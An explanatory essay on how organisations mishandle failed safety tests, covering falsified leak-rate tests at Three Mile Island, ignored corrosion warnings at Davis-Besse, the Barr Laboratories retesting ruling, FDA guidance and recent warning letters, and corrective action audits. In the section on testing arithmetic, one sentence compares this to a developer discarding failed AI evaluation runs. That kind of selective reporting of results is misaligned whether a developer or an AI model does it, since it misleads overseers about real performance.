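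Unit 1, the neighbouring reactor under the same owner, offers a rough check on this. *TMI-1 Restart*, an NRC staff report from July 1984, covers 645 leak tests there. In 38 of them, or 5.9 percent, someone had added water or hydrogen, or exchanged coolant, without properly accounting for it. When NRC staff recalculated the results, 35 of the 38 would still have passed. Staff at Unit 1 also commonly discarded tests they considered invalid, but investigators found no apparent motive for falsifying results and no conclusive evidence that anyone had done so. Discarding tests seems to have grown into falsification at Unit 2, where it was hard to pass honestly.

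Threats from superiors seem to have played little part. All the operators denied that anyone had ordered them to falsify a test, although at least four had some impression that supervisors expected it as a last resort. The hearing board found a general sense of pressure to keep the plant running, but no fear of punishment for failing to get a good result. Hartman gave a similar account, saying that when a supervisor assigned him a leak test, the instruction was simply to "get a good one".

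None of the NRC's inquiries set out to explain why the two tests fared so differently, so this account is an inference from what they recorded. It is also consistent with what investigators learned from interviews. The operators interviewed did not know why the limit on unidentified leakage existed and thought it had to do with radiation escaping into the air. Because they did not connect the limit with a cracked pipe, they would have found it easier to treat the test as paperwork.

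### Hartman's allegations and the prosecution

Hartman raised his concerns with his immediate supervisor before he resigned on 30 March 1979, two days after the accident. A television programme later implied that the company had harassed and threatened him, but Hartman denied this, and Martin found nothing improper in his departure.

He described the falsified tests to the NRC's accident investigators on 22 May 1979 and spoke to the agency twice more that autumn. The investigators were trying to explain the accident, and nobody at the NRC followed up his allegation about the tests. The agency opened an inquiry only in March 1980, ten months after first hearing the allegation, when it learned that the television programme was about to broadcast his account.

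The inquiry lasted about three weeks. Unit 2's 15 other licensed operators acknowledged that crews threw away bad results with the approval of their immediate supervisors. On 10 April the operators refused to give further interviews without subpoenas, and on 28 April the NRC referred the case to the Department of Justice. The NRC interviewed nobody else about the matter until the summer of 1983.

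A first grand jury disbanded in November 1981 without charging anyone. A second indicted Metropolitan Edison on 11 counts in November 1983, and the company reached a plea agreement in February 1984. It pleaded guilty to one count, which Hayes describes as knowingly using an inaccurate and meaningless procedure to generate results that appeared to show leakage within the limit. It pleaded no contest to six others, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and prosecutors dropped the remaining four.

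The indictment named only the company, so the NRC had to decide what to do about individuals. In 1985 it barred Unit 2's former operators and several of its managers from responsible jobs at Unit 1 unless the commission approved, and it ordered a hearing. The hearing board sat for 33 days and reported in May 1987. It found that many operators had manipulated tests or falsified results. Shift foremen had approved results that almost nobody believed, which the board called "remarkably unprofessional". It found shift supervisors who had taken no part in the tests guilty of "culpable neglect" for failing to make sure crews followed the rules, and said the same of four managers above them. The board held James Floyd, the supervisor of operations, most responsible and found that he had not been fully candid in his testimony.

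In April 1988 the commission lifted the restriction for everyone except Floyd. It reasoned that years had passed, that the plant had improved its tests and management, and that the irregularities had resulted directly from management's failures in training and procedures. NRC staff had by then investigated ten of the operators individually. In its index of those reviews, the NRC (2024) says the tests were done in a "frivolous manner" and the results were sometimes false, but the commission was satisfied with the ten operators' performance since then. The other 25 people under the restriction had received less scrutiny, and some had received none.

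It seems fair to blame management for the discarded tests, since superiors knew about the practice and the training was wrong. Blaming management for the added hydrogen is less convincing, because no misreading of the technical specifications could lead an operator to think that adding gas in the last minutes of a test would make it more accurate.

### Was there a link to the accident?

*Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*, a page by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says that falsified results allowed Unit 2 to keep running when it should have shut down for repairs. The NRC's findings largely support this for the weeks just before the accident. Martin reported that unidentified leakage rose above 1 gallon a minute in late December 1978, then did so again in early March 1979 and stayed there until the accident. If the crew had recognised the March leakage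 and obeyed the licence, they would have shut the reactor down within a day. It is uncertain whether the reactor would still have been shut down on 28 March, because the plant might have found and repaired the leak and restarted by then.

Neither Martin nor Hayes reports evidence that the leakage caused the accident. The accident began when the normal feedwater supply failed and a relief valve on the pressurizer opened and then failed to close, letting coolant escape. The known leakage before the accident came mainly from different valves, the pressurizer's safety valves, and never exceeded its own limit of 10 gallons a minute. One shift supervisor was worried about that leakage and may have suggested a shutdown to colleagues, but investigators found no formal request.

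Martin's dates also suggest that the operators' distrust was often justified. He lists only two periods in which unidentified leakage actually exceeded the limit, so many of the failed tests that crews discarded in other months were probably false alarms. The leakage in March 1979 was real, but by then the crews had spent months treating every failure as a computer error, and they had no reliable test with which to recognize a real one.

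## Recorded warnings that were not acted on at Davis-Besse, 1996–2002

Staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio mostly kept their evidence of a leak, unlike crews at Three Mile Island, who threw theirs away. They filed reports, took photographs and filmed the top of the reactor vessel at three successive refuelling shutdowns while boric acid corroded a hole in it. They found the hole in March 2002 only because a part moved during a repair.

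### How the acid got through the steel

The top of the reactor vessel, called the head, is a dome of carbon steel 6.63 inches (17 cm) thick. The control rods pass through it inside metal tubes called nozzles. The cooling water contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear reaction. If water escapes through a cracked nozzle, much of it quickly turns to steam and leaves the acid behind.

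Dry boric acid does little harm to hot steel, but according to tests described in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002, wet acid can dissolve about 4 inches (10 cm) a year. The leak that supplies the acid can be too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly.

On 5 March 2002, workers were repairing cracks in Nozzle 3 when it tipped to one side. More than six inches of steel should have held it upright. They found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 cm²) beside the nozzle, which went through the steel to a thin stainless steel liner. Engineers had added the liner to prevent corrosion, but it was now holding back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. If the liner had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant through the hole.

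### What staff recorded and how the company explained it

Staff inspected the reactor vessel head through small drainage openings during each refuelling, about every two years. In 1996 an engineer estimated that they could see only 50 to 60 percent of it this way, and they could not see the centre. Managers had considered cutting larger openings in 1990, but they cancelled that plan, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times, mainly because of cost. According to working notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), staff in the group that reviewed such projects had not watched the inspection videos.

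The main reports in the corrective action programme were these:

| Year | What staff reported | What the company did with the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-coloured acid deposits at a nozzle near the edge of the head | Left it open for nearly three years, then closed it partly on the assumption that dry acid would not corrode the head |
| 1998 | More deposits, a larger share of them red or brown | Blamed old leaks from joints above the head, and took the colour as a sign of age |
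| 1999 | Iron oxide (rust) in the filters of radiation monitors | Installed temporary air filters and planned a search for leaks at the next refuelling |
| 2000 | About 15 gallons (57 litres) of red-brown deposits that had flowed out of the drainage openings | Did not evaluate possible corrosion |
| 2000 | Deposits around the nozzles | Blamed the joints again and recorded no damage after washing the head |
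| 2001 | Boric acid in the monitors' filters, which needed frequent replacement | Discussed a plan to find the leak, but assigned no action to make sure it happened |

The NRC task force found that the plant had classified some significant problems as routine and so did not have to look for their underlying causes.

Attributing a leak to a flange instead of a nozzle could also spare the plant the cost of a shutdown. Flanges are the joints that connect the nozzles to the machinery that moves the control rods. The plant could legally operate with a leaking flange if unidentified leakage stayed below 1 gallon a minute, the same limit as at Three Mile Island. But a nozzle leak was a leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, and the technical specifications required an immediate shutdown for any such leak, however small.

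Flanges of this design had a long history of leaking, so it was reasonable at first to attribute the deposits to them. This explanation became less reasonable when staff found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only minor leakage in 1998, while the deposits kept growing.

In 2000 staff identified five flanges that might be leaking, and four showed clear signs of it. At the fifth, directly above Nozzle 3, the acid lay only underneath the flange, so it might have come from the nozzle below. The plant repaired the flange, but the NRC task force found no record that anyone had considered the nozzle as a possible source.

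### Clogged filters and dirty coolers

Boric acid was also getting into the air of the containment building and coating the coolers that keep the building's temperature down. Staff cleaned the coolers 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. The engineer responsible for them told investigators that he requested the next cleaning as soon as the last one had finished.

The radiation monitors, which sample the air to detect leaks, normally needed new filters once a month. From late 1998 they needed them weekly, and at times daily. In May 1999 a reddish-brown dust began to collect on the filters. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide and thought it probably came from a very small steam leak.

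The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, installed large air filters to catch the dust and moved the monitors' sampling points to places where less of it collected. It also asked the NRC to relax a rule that could force a shutdown within hours when monitors failed. The NRC agreed in November 1999, but the official handling the request did not know that the filters were clogging. These steps kept the reactor running, but moving the sampling points probably made the monitors worse at detecting leaks.

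The company's second explanation for the acid in the air was a pipe change it had made in October 1998, which let any leakage from some relief valves escape into the building. It reversed the change during a shutdown in May 1999, when staff also checked the flanges and found no leaks. Total unidentified leakage fell but stayed at three to five times its earlier average, and the coolers needed 11 more cleanings. By then neither explanation fitted the evidence. However, leakage was still well below 1 gallon a minute, so the licence set no deadline for finding another explanation.

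In 1998 boric acid from a leaking valve at the plant completely dissolved one steel nut, dissolved 93 percent of another and damaged a third. FirstEnergy responded with an hour of training and a test that included a question on the signs of corrosion. Some people who took the training still did not understand what red-brown acid meant when they saw it on the head in 2000, and others who worked on the head had not attended. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer ended an industry workshop talk on the lessons of the valve leak with the slide "May your boric acid always be white!" while the reactor was running with red-brown acid still on its head.

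### Where escalation stopped

The people who inspected the head in April 2000 were astonished by the amount of acid, and on the videos they talk of "mountains" of it. One engineer began a checklist and recommended a detailed inspection, but nobody completed the checklist. Workers washed the head with hot, pressurised water, and after the first day someone removed the equipment without consulting the engineer in charge. Workers put the head back on the vessel that day, as scheduled, with acid still piled near its centre.

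Some managers knew this. A senior manager watched the video of the head before cleaning and approved the use of water, but told investigators he had no further involvement. Other people received a false account. The plant's newsletter said that workers had successfully cleaned the head. Quality auditors, whose job was to give management an independent view, praised the engineers' persistence in cleaning it thoroughly, but they relied on the written report and did not look at the head or the videos.

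Someone raised a concern about the extent of the cleaning with the plant's ombudsman, who was supposed to handle concerns outside the normal chain of command. The ombudsman apparently never processed it as a concern, and investigators found no record of it in the files.

The company had also given engineers a reason to report fewer problems. Inflation-adjusted spending on engineering at the plant fell by almost 60 percent between 1991 and 2001, and the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123. Managers often assigned a problem to the person who had reported it, which added to the workload of engineers who already had too much to do.

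The NRC also failed to act on warnings. Its senior resident inspector at the plant knew about acid on the head in 2000 but did not consider it significant, and he neither investigated nor told his supervisor. The supervisor already knew about the coolers and filters, and raised most such issues at the region's daily meetings over about three years, but senior managers mostly did not remember them. In 2001 a team reviewing the corrective action programme saw a one-line summary of an acid leak from the drainage openings, but did not select the full report, which gave the colour and the 15 gallons, for review.

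NRC staffing was part of the reason the warnings were not acted on. For about a year from November 1998, while the filters were clogging fastest, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. The NRC spent 1,422 inspection hours there in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region. It considered Davis-Besse a good performer and gave priority to plants with known problems.

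### The delay to February 2002

In spring 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. These are more dangerous than lengthwise cracks because they could cause a nozzle to break off. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November every other plant with a reactor of the same make had found cracked nozzles.

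FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling in spring 2002 to examine the nozzles. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of 2001, but on 29 November the director of the responsible office accepted a compromise. FirstEnergy could run Davis-Besse until 16 February if it took extra precautions and then examined every nozzle.

The NRC reasoned that a nozzle was unlikely to break off in the additional seven weeks, given the precautions and the size of the cracks it expected. It did not consider whether a leaking nozzle might have corroded the head. Much of the relevant evidence was on videos that FirstEnergy had not shown the NRC. The company had presented still pictures of nozzles free of heavy deposits and said that some acid remained, but gave no details of the amount or colour.

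In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, criticised the decision to delay the shutdown. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) quotes the five findings and responds to them as the commission's chairman. The Inspector General found that the NRC had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough.

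The commission called four of the findings unjustified, unfair and misleading. It pointed out that the December date was not fixed, because the NRC had invited plants to justify a later one. The cracks turned out to be of the predicted size and type, and none posed an immediate danger. Meserve also stressed that the expert staff had unanimously agreed there was no significant safety concern. The agency's own task force, however, reported that a few staff members disagreed at the meeting where they discussed the decision.

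The commission accepted part of the fifth finding. It agreed that staff should have documented their reasons earlier and that they had misunderstood one of the precautions, which was to have an additional operator in the control room. The NRC had announced its decision in a letter of 4 December 2001 that gave no analysis. It set out its safety evaluation a year later.

The commission's defence is fairly good on whether a nozzle would break off before mid-February, which its staff had asked, but weaker on whether that was the right question. Meserve called the corrosion unexpected, but the NRC and the industry had discussed this kind of damage in 1993. They decided that inspections would catch a leak before it did serious harm, and the NRC never checked whether plants inspected well enough to do so. The delay probably mattered less than the years before it, because even at 4 inches a year,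 seven weeks of corrosion would remove only about half an inch of steel.

### Causes, penalties and restart

In its own analysis, FirstEnergy named safety culture as a root cause. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture in the ROP*, a training text on the agency's Reactor Oversight Process, the company listed too little focus on nuclear safety, poor analysis of safety implications, repairs that dealt with symptoms, and a failure to apply lessons from experience.

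In March 2002 the NRC told FirstEnergy that it could not restart the reactor without the agency's approval (NRC, 2002). The reactor stayed shut until March 2004, and outside specialists assessed the plant's safety culture before the restart. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the agency about the reactor vessel head.

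An NRC task force also examined the agency itself and made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The Inspector General opened a second inquiry, into the agency's conduct during the 2000 refuelling. Bell (2004) noted in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that NRC staff had acknowledged an "institutional failure".

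### Safety culture in NRC oversight

In 2006 the NRC changed its oversight to give more weight to safety culture. When inspectors find a deficiency, the agency now labels the main cause with an "aspect" of culture where one applies, such as failing to look for trends across problem reports. Several findings with the same aspect in one assessment period form a theme. If the theme appears in at least three consecutive assessment letters, the NRC treats it as a wider issue. The changes also gave the agency a process for deciding when a plant needs a full culture evaluation, and guidance for doing its own evaluations.

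The NRC's 2011 policy statement extended its expectations beyond reactors to everyone it regulates, including suppliers of safety parts. Its nine traits cover leadership, work processes, communication, finding and fixing problems, continuous learning, respect, personal accountability, freedom to raise concerns and a questioning attitude. In 2014 the NRC and the industry added a tenth trait, decision-making, for reactors. The statement is not itself a binding rule.

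Most of the traits describe something that went wrong at Davis-Besse, but it is unclear whether the new labels would have exposed those problems. The NRC attaches the labels only to inspection findings, so an inspector must first notice a problem. Under the oversight system that began in 2000, inspectors made numerous minor findings at Davis-Besse before the discovery, but none concerned coolant leaks or boric acid.

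The NRC's 1996 policy on raising concerns has a similar limit. Protection from retaliation encourages workers to speak, but someone with authority also has to answer them. The NRC also expects workers to have their concerns reviewed promptly and resolved, and to be told what happened. Davis-Besse had an ombudsman by 1998, but the concern about cleaning the head was still not acted on. The investigators did not report that anyone had punished the person who raised it.

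### Can inspectors judge a culture?

One objection is that inspectors cannot reliably judge a culture, and Davis-Besse partly supports it. Nearly everyone the task force interviewed in the NRC's regional office had thought the plant performed well, and the plant's managers believed their corrective action programme was working well. The NRC partly accepts this objection. It treats labelled findings as possible signs of a weak culture, and draws conclusions only from assessments by qualified staff.

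Investigators also judged the culture at Davis-Besse after they knew about the hole, when almost any lapse would have looked like a sign of poor culture. One plant judged in hindsight cannot show that a low culture score predicts safety problems. A proper test would score many plants first and then compare their later safety records. It would also have to account for causes that affect both the scores and the records, since a plant that loses 44 percent of its engineers may well have unhappier staff and more unrepaired leaks.

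Even without a safety culture score, NRC inspectors could have asked Davis-Besse why the filters were still collecting rust after the company had fixed the valves it blamed. In their 1999 reports, inspectors noted that the source of the rust was unknown and that the plant would search for it at the next refuelling. The NRC has no record that any inspector followed up on that search.

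## Out-of-specification drug tests and the Barr Laboratories ruling

At Davis-Besse, staff blamed leaking flanges for deposits that came from a cracked nozzle. A drug laboratory can more easily blame a bad result on an analyst's mistake. Analysts do make mistakes, and repeating a test is usually quick and cheap. In the early 1990s, a US court had to decide when a drug company may retest and disregard the first result.

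### What Barr did with failed results

Barr Laboratories made generic drugs in Northvale, New Jersey, and Pomona, New York. FDA inspectors criticised it in 1989 for not investigating bad results and not explaining its retests. They came back in 1991 and again in 1992, when they listed 75 criticisms at Northvale and 47 at Pomona. Barr sued the agency that April over what it saw as ad hoc regulation, and the government sued Barr in June. Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* on 4 February 1993. He found that FDA's regulations were vague and that Barr had ignored repeated criticism for at least four years.

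Until shortly before the case, Barr rarely investigated failed results, or at least rarely recorded doing so. One Barr witness said the company's microbiology laboratory used to discard the first result without evaluating it.

By the time of the hearings, Barr had a set procedure for failed chemical tests. If the laboratory found an error in the test, it rejected the result. If it found none, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the average was within the limits. If the average failed, Barr took a new sample from the batch and began a formal investigation.

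Barr released some batches despite worrying test results. In a batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets contained only 64.8 percent of the intended codeine. The minimum for a single tablet is 75 percent under the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets testing standards for American drugs. Barr tested 50 more tablets, all of which passed, and released the batch. But this test is meant to find uneven tablets, and a badly mixed batch will still contain many good ones. If 2 percent of the tablets were that weak, 50 tests would miss all of them 36 percent of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36).

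### What the judge decided

FDA argued that any out-of-specification result meant a failed batch unless the company could invalidate the result. Its expert would have failed a batch for one bad tablet in a million tested. Barr argued that a batch had not failed until further tests confirmed the result. Judge Wolin called FDA's approach extreme, but he still required companies to investigate every out-of-specification result. Whether the batch has failed depends on the findings.

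The investigation must begin before any retest. The analyst and a supervisor check the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and record each step. They do not have to find the cause, because Wolin accepted that some influences on a test leave no evidence. Several failing results, contamination or a product mix-up require a full investigation that includes production and quality staff. Wolin gave companies 30 business days from when the problem occurred to complete any investigation.

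The judge based the amount of retesting he allowed on what the investigators found. If the analyst had spoiled the test, a limited retest could replace it. If nobody could find a cause, the company had to run more retests, enough to tell whether the first result was a fluke. If the fault lay in manufacturing, the first result was genuine and further testing could not improve the product.

Wolin also required companies to decide in advance when testing stops, and to reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory. He left the number of retests to scientific judgement and objected to using one fixed rule for every product, whatever its history. In a footnote based on an FDA inspector's testimony, he wrote that three passes out of four or five out of six would not be enough, "but possibly 7 of 8", well above Barr's two out of three.

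Wolin was stricter about resampling, which means taking new material from the batch. A company may resample where the USP provides for it, or where there is evidence that the original sample did not represent the batch. For example, someone might have taken the first fifty tablets off the machine instead of collecting tablets throughout the run. Barr resampled whenever its averages failed, which Wolin would not accept.

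Judge Wolin told companies to generally avoid averaging test results because it hides the differences between them. He made an exception for microbiological assays, which measure a drug's strength by its effect on living organisms and whose results vary a good deal. He made a similar distinction for outlier tests, which calculate whether one result lies unusually far from the others. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) allowed outlier tests for biological assays but did not mention them for chemical ones, and Wolin interpreted that omission as a prohibition.

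He granted a preliminary injunction that prohibited Barr from distributing 24 products until studies showed that its manufacturing process reliably produced good batches. These products accounted for about 40 percent of Barr's sales, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. Another 15 products needed the same studies but could stay on the market if Barr properly retested existing batches.

FDA had also asked for the recall of 15 batches, and Wolin ordered the recall of 12. One of the other three, a batch of hydroxyzine capsules, had failed two kinds of test. Barr found that analysts had not followed the procedure in one of them, but it had no direct evidence of a mistake in the other. Wolin declined to order the batch's recall because Barr had investigated both problems thoroughly and based its decision on all the data.

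The case ended with a consent order in November 1994. According to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported*, Barr had to tell the FDA about every out-of-specification result on a reintroduced product for two years, unless it had clearly documented a laboratory error. Barr had to report each result within three working days of determining the cause or within 30 days of the first result, whichever came sooner, even if the failure was still unexplained.

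### The arithmetic of testing into compliance

Suppose a batch is so weak that it fails 80 percent of its tests. If a company tests it five times, the probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. With ten tests, it is about 89 percent. If the company keeps only the pass, the records will show a good batch. The same arithmetic applies to an AI evaluation if a developer discards the failed runs.

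A stricter retesting rule catches more bad batches but also rejects more good ones. The table shows the chance that a company releases a batch after a first failure, under three possible retesting rules. It covers a bad batch that fails 80 percent of its tests, a borderline batch that fails half, and a good batch that fails 5 percent.

| What the company requires after the first failure | Bad batch released | Borderline batch released | Good batch released |
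|---|---|---|---|
| One pass in up to four retests | 59% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Two retests, both passing | 4% | 25% | 90% |
| Seven retests, all passing | 0.001% | 0.8% | 70% |

The middle rule is roughly the one in the Barr ruling, which also required the average to pass. It stops most bad batches but lets through a quarter of the borderline ones. Requiring seven passes would stop nearly all bad and borderline batches, but the company would also reject 30 percent of good batches that had failed once by chance. These figures assume the tests are independent. If an analyst prepared the sample badly, every retest of it could be wrong in the same way.

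Averaging can hide a failure even when the company keeps every result. Suppose a drug must contain at least 90 percent of the labelled amount. The first test gives 88 percent, and two retests give 93 and 92. The average is 91, so Barr's procedure would have released the batch even though nobody had found an error in the first test. A manager who sees only the average cannot tell that the first test failed.

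The average is also weak evidence that the batch is above 90. It exceeds the limit by only 1 point, while its standard error (how far an average is likely to be from the true value) is about 1.5 points with three results this scattered.

FDA compares two sets of results that both average 90, the bottom of the acceptable range of 90 to 110. Results of 89, 90 and 91 suggest that the batch is at the limit, and the retests tend to confirm the failure. Results of 80, 85 and 105 vary so much that the test may be unreliable.

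### FDA's procedure after a failed test

FDA published draft guidance on out-of-specification results in 1998, issued the final version in 2006 and revised it in May 2022. The guidance covers chemical tests and explains binding regulations, but is not itself binding. It follows Wolin's ruling on many points, including the duty to investigate and the limits on outlier tests.

Suppose again that an analyst measures 88 against a lower limit of 90. The analyst should check the result against the limit before discarding the prepared solutions, and keep them for the supervisor if they are stable. An analyst who spills some of the sample should record the spill and stop. FDA does not want anyone to finish a test they already expect to invalidate, because they could then wait for the result before deciding whether the spill mattered.

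Besides the method, the calculations and the instrument, the supervisor checks the raw data, the solvents and the reference standards, and compares the method's performance with its past record. The supervisor can use the solutions that the analyst kept to test a guess about what went wrong. For example, if the instrument may have malfunctioned briefly, the laboratory can run the same solution through it again. A reading of 99 would be strong evidence that the instrument malfunctioned, while a second reading of 88 would suggest another cause.

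If the supervisor finds no clear laboratory error, the company's quality unit leads a full investigation involving manufacturing and any other department that might be responsible. Investigators review the production records, check whether the problem has occurred before and consider batches already sold. An outside laboratory must give the manufacturer its data at this stage, since it cannot see what happened in the factory.

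The investigation may include retests, up to a maximum that the company set in advance. FDA does not prescribe this number but expects the company to consider how variable the method is when setting it. FDA also often expects a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, to do the retesting. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last permitted retest, the company must reject the batch or hold it pending further investigation. Retesting beyond the maximum should be rare and needs a new protocol, which the quality unit approves before testing starts. After rejecting a batch, the company can test it as often as it likes to find the cause of the failure.

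The quality unit uses every individual result to decide what happens to the batch. It can disregard the 88 only if someone observed and documented a problem with the test that caused it, in which case the retest result replaces it. If the investigation confirms the 88, the company should reject the batch.

If the investigation neither confirms the out-of-specification result nor finds its cause, the result remains valid and the quality unit must give it full weight. FDA allows release only if a full investigation shows that the result does not reflect the batch's quality, and it tells companies to err on the side of caution. A nuclear plant has less freedom because it must declare a pump that fails a test inoperable while it looks for the cause.

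FDA gives an example of a batch that might be released despite an unexplained failure. The first result is 89.5, and seven retests fall between 98.8 and 99.1. Investigators find no laboratory error, production was normal, the product has a good history and the batch's other tests agree with the retests. The quality unit might reasonably conclude that the 89.5 was wrong. If the company decides that the cause lay outside manufacturing, it still has to work out how its laboratory could have made an error that the investigation missed.

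### Warning letters in 2025 and 2026

FDA continues to find companies that invalidate failing results without evidence. In November 2025 it sent the warning letter *Rhyz Analytical Labs* (2025) to a US laboratory that tests products for other companies. *FDA Warning Letter Criticises Handling of OOS Results at a Contract Laboratory* reports that the laboratory blamed several microbiological failures on an "unknown laboratory error" and relied on retests. Nobody can have observed and documented an unknown error, so this explanation does not justify invalidating the results. The laboratory acknowledged that it had no formal system for handling such results. FDA told it to commission an independent review of every result it had invalidated for US products over three years, including whether the evidence justified each decision.

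*FDA to Akums*, an article from DSRV Intelligence, a commercial service for drug makers, describes a similar letter from February 2026. Akums Drugs and Pharmaceuticals, in Haridwar, India, had attributed failures to "analyst error" or "laboratory error" without scientific proof of either.

FDA's *Tower Laboratories Ltd* (2025) describes tablets from Tower Laboratories in Michigan that failed a test of their strength nine months into stability testing, which checks how a drug keeps over time. Tower's retests also failed. The company blamed microscopic defects in the packaging but did not show how these could have caused the failures. It had given the same explanation at an inspection in 2021, also without evidence. Tower acknowledged that the defects might affect how well the drug worked, but it took no action over the failing batches on the market and did not tell its customers about the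 results.

Some companies do not explain their failed results. According to RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls inadequate investigations*, the Californian company Spa De Soleil did not properly investigate 51 failing results between May 2024 and July 2025, and kept testing to obtain passing ones. *FDA Warning Letter*, a trade summary of another case, describes a company that averaged a failed result with others and released the batch. When 17 samples of another product exceeded the upper limit, the company crossed out the limit in the batch record and handwrote a higher one.

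### The invalidation rate as a measure of quality

FDA wants senior managers to watch for trends in out-of-specification results. They can track the invalidation rate, which is the share of these results that a laboratory invalidates. If a laboratory has 100 such results in a year and invalidates 80, it is either making a lot of mistakes or excusing bad batches, and managers can't tell which from the rate alone.

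The rate can also rise without the laboratory getting worse. Suppose a laboratory makes 20 errors a year that produce false failures, while the factory produces 80 real ones. The rate is 20 percent (20 out of 100). If the factory has only 10 real failures the next year and the laboratory again makes 20 errors, the rate rises to 67 percent (20 out of 30). A manager who also compares the number of errors with the total number of tests can avoid being misled.

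A laboratory could also keep its invalidation rate low by not recording failures. FDA's *Microbiological Testing Consulting LLC* (2026) describes a laboratory whose managers said they had conducted only two investigations in two years, one into a product and one into water. Records from one of its customers showed that the laboratory had reported several other bad results over the same period. An invalidation rate calculated from the laboratory's own files would have been based on only two cases. An auditor therefore has to check that every failure has been counted before drawing conclusions from the rate.

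### Did the judge misread random variation?

Repeated tests of the same material give different results even when the analyst makes no mistakes. In BioPharm International's *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007), a critic of the ruling considers limits set two standard deviations (a measure of scatter) either side of the average. About 5 percent of results will fall outside such limits by chance, even when nothing is wrong with the batch or the test. The critic would retest at once, because an unlucky result will probably not recur, and would run more retests if the two results disagreed. Wolin's ruling requires the laboratory to look first for a cause that may not exist. The critic thinks this tempts laboratories to blame the analyst so they can retest, a practice FDA keeps finding.

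This objection is more serious when the limits are narrow. If they were set at two standard deviations, a laboratory that ran 200 tests a month would get about ten false failures, and most of the investigations would find nothing. But a drug's limits can be far wider than the scatter of the test. In FDA's example of an unexplained failure, the seven retests are within 0.3 points of each other, and the first result is more than 9 points below them. Ordinary variation in the method is very unlikely to produce such a gap. Something probably happened to the sample or the test, and it makes sense to look for the cause before retesting.

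The critic has a stronger argument about outlier tests, pointing out that the USP does not mention geometry either. Wolin's reasoning was weak here, and the USP later extended its advice on outlier tests to chemistry. FDA still does not let companies use them to invalidate chemical results, but its reason is better. An outlier test can show that a result is unusual but not why, so FDA allows companies to use one only to describe how far a result is from the rest.

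FDA has also answered part of the criticism of averaging by restricting when companies may do it. A company may average repeated measurements if its written method specified this in advance and limited how much the measurements can differ, but it may not respond to a failing result by averaging it with retests.

The critic also says that Wolin required seven passes to overcome one failure, and that some companies adopted this as a rule. Wolin had only called seven out of eight a possibility, and he rejected inflexible rules. Companies may still have wanted a number they could defend to an inspector. In *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion*, the statistician Torbeck considered how many retests a company should run and concluded that seven out of eight "may be as good as any". This suggests that statisticians had no obviously better number.

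After the ruling, an FDA official named Vogel told an industry meeting that poor responses to out-of-specification results were a common theme in the agency's major enforcement actions, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. Companies at the meeting worried that FDA would restrict retesting, averaging and outlier tests too tightly. Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented* reports that Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, warned that companies might cut back on tests they did not need to release a batch, in case inspectors misinterpreted the additional results. Cutting those tests would leave companies with fewer failures to investigate but less information about their drugs.

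## How inspectors audit a corrective action programme

Managers at Davis-Besse believed their corrective action programme was working well while acid ate through the reactor vessel head. An audit lets people who had no part in the original decisions check them. Auditors can't re-examine every problem at a plant that records thousands a year, so they choose a sample and follow each problem in it through the records.

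### Tracing a failed test

Suppose an auditor picks the pump that had to deliver 200 gallons a minute and delivered 185. The auditor starts with the raw test record, the sheet or instrument file from the day of the test. Later summaries are less reliable, as Davis-Besse's own quality auditors showed when they praised the cleaning of the vessel head based on a written report.

The auditor then checks each stage against the one before it.

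| Stage | What the auditor checks | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Test record | The reading, the limit, who took the reading and whether there were earlier attempts | The pump ran four times that day, but the file holds one result |
| Entry in the programme | Whether it matches the test record, and how soon the senior operator heard | The entry says "flow slightly low" and leaves out the 185 |
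| Ranking | Whether the rank follows the plant's own rules | Staff ranked a failed safety pump as routine maintenance |
| Cause | The evidence for it, and whether anyone checked similar pumps | Staff gave the same cause last year, and the repair did not work |
| Repair | The work order, the parts used and later test results | Staff closed the entry when they ordered the part |

A sample drawn from the programme's own entries includes only problems that somebody reported. To find failures that nobody entered, the auditor also has to check other records, such as control room logs, work orders and orders for spare parts, for faults missing from the programme. If mechanics replaced the same fuel control twice in one spring and the programme has only one entry, somebody probably left a failure out. The auditor can also ask operators which equipment gives them trouble and then check whether the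 programme has entries for it.

Auditors can also compare the logs with the programme's entries to estimate roughly how many failures are missing. If an auditor finds 40 equipment failures in the logs and 30 of them have entries, the programme records about 75 percent of failures, assuming those 40 are typical. A plant with 300 such entries would then probably have had about 400 failures. The true number could be higher, because a crew that keeps a failure out of the programme may also keep it out of the log.

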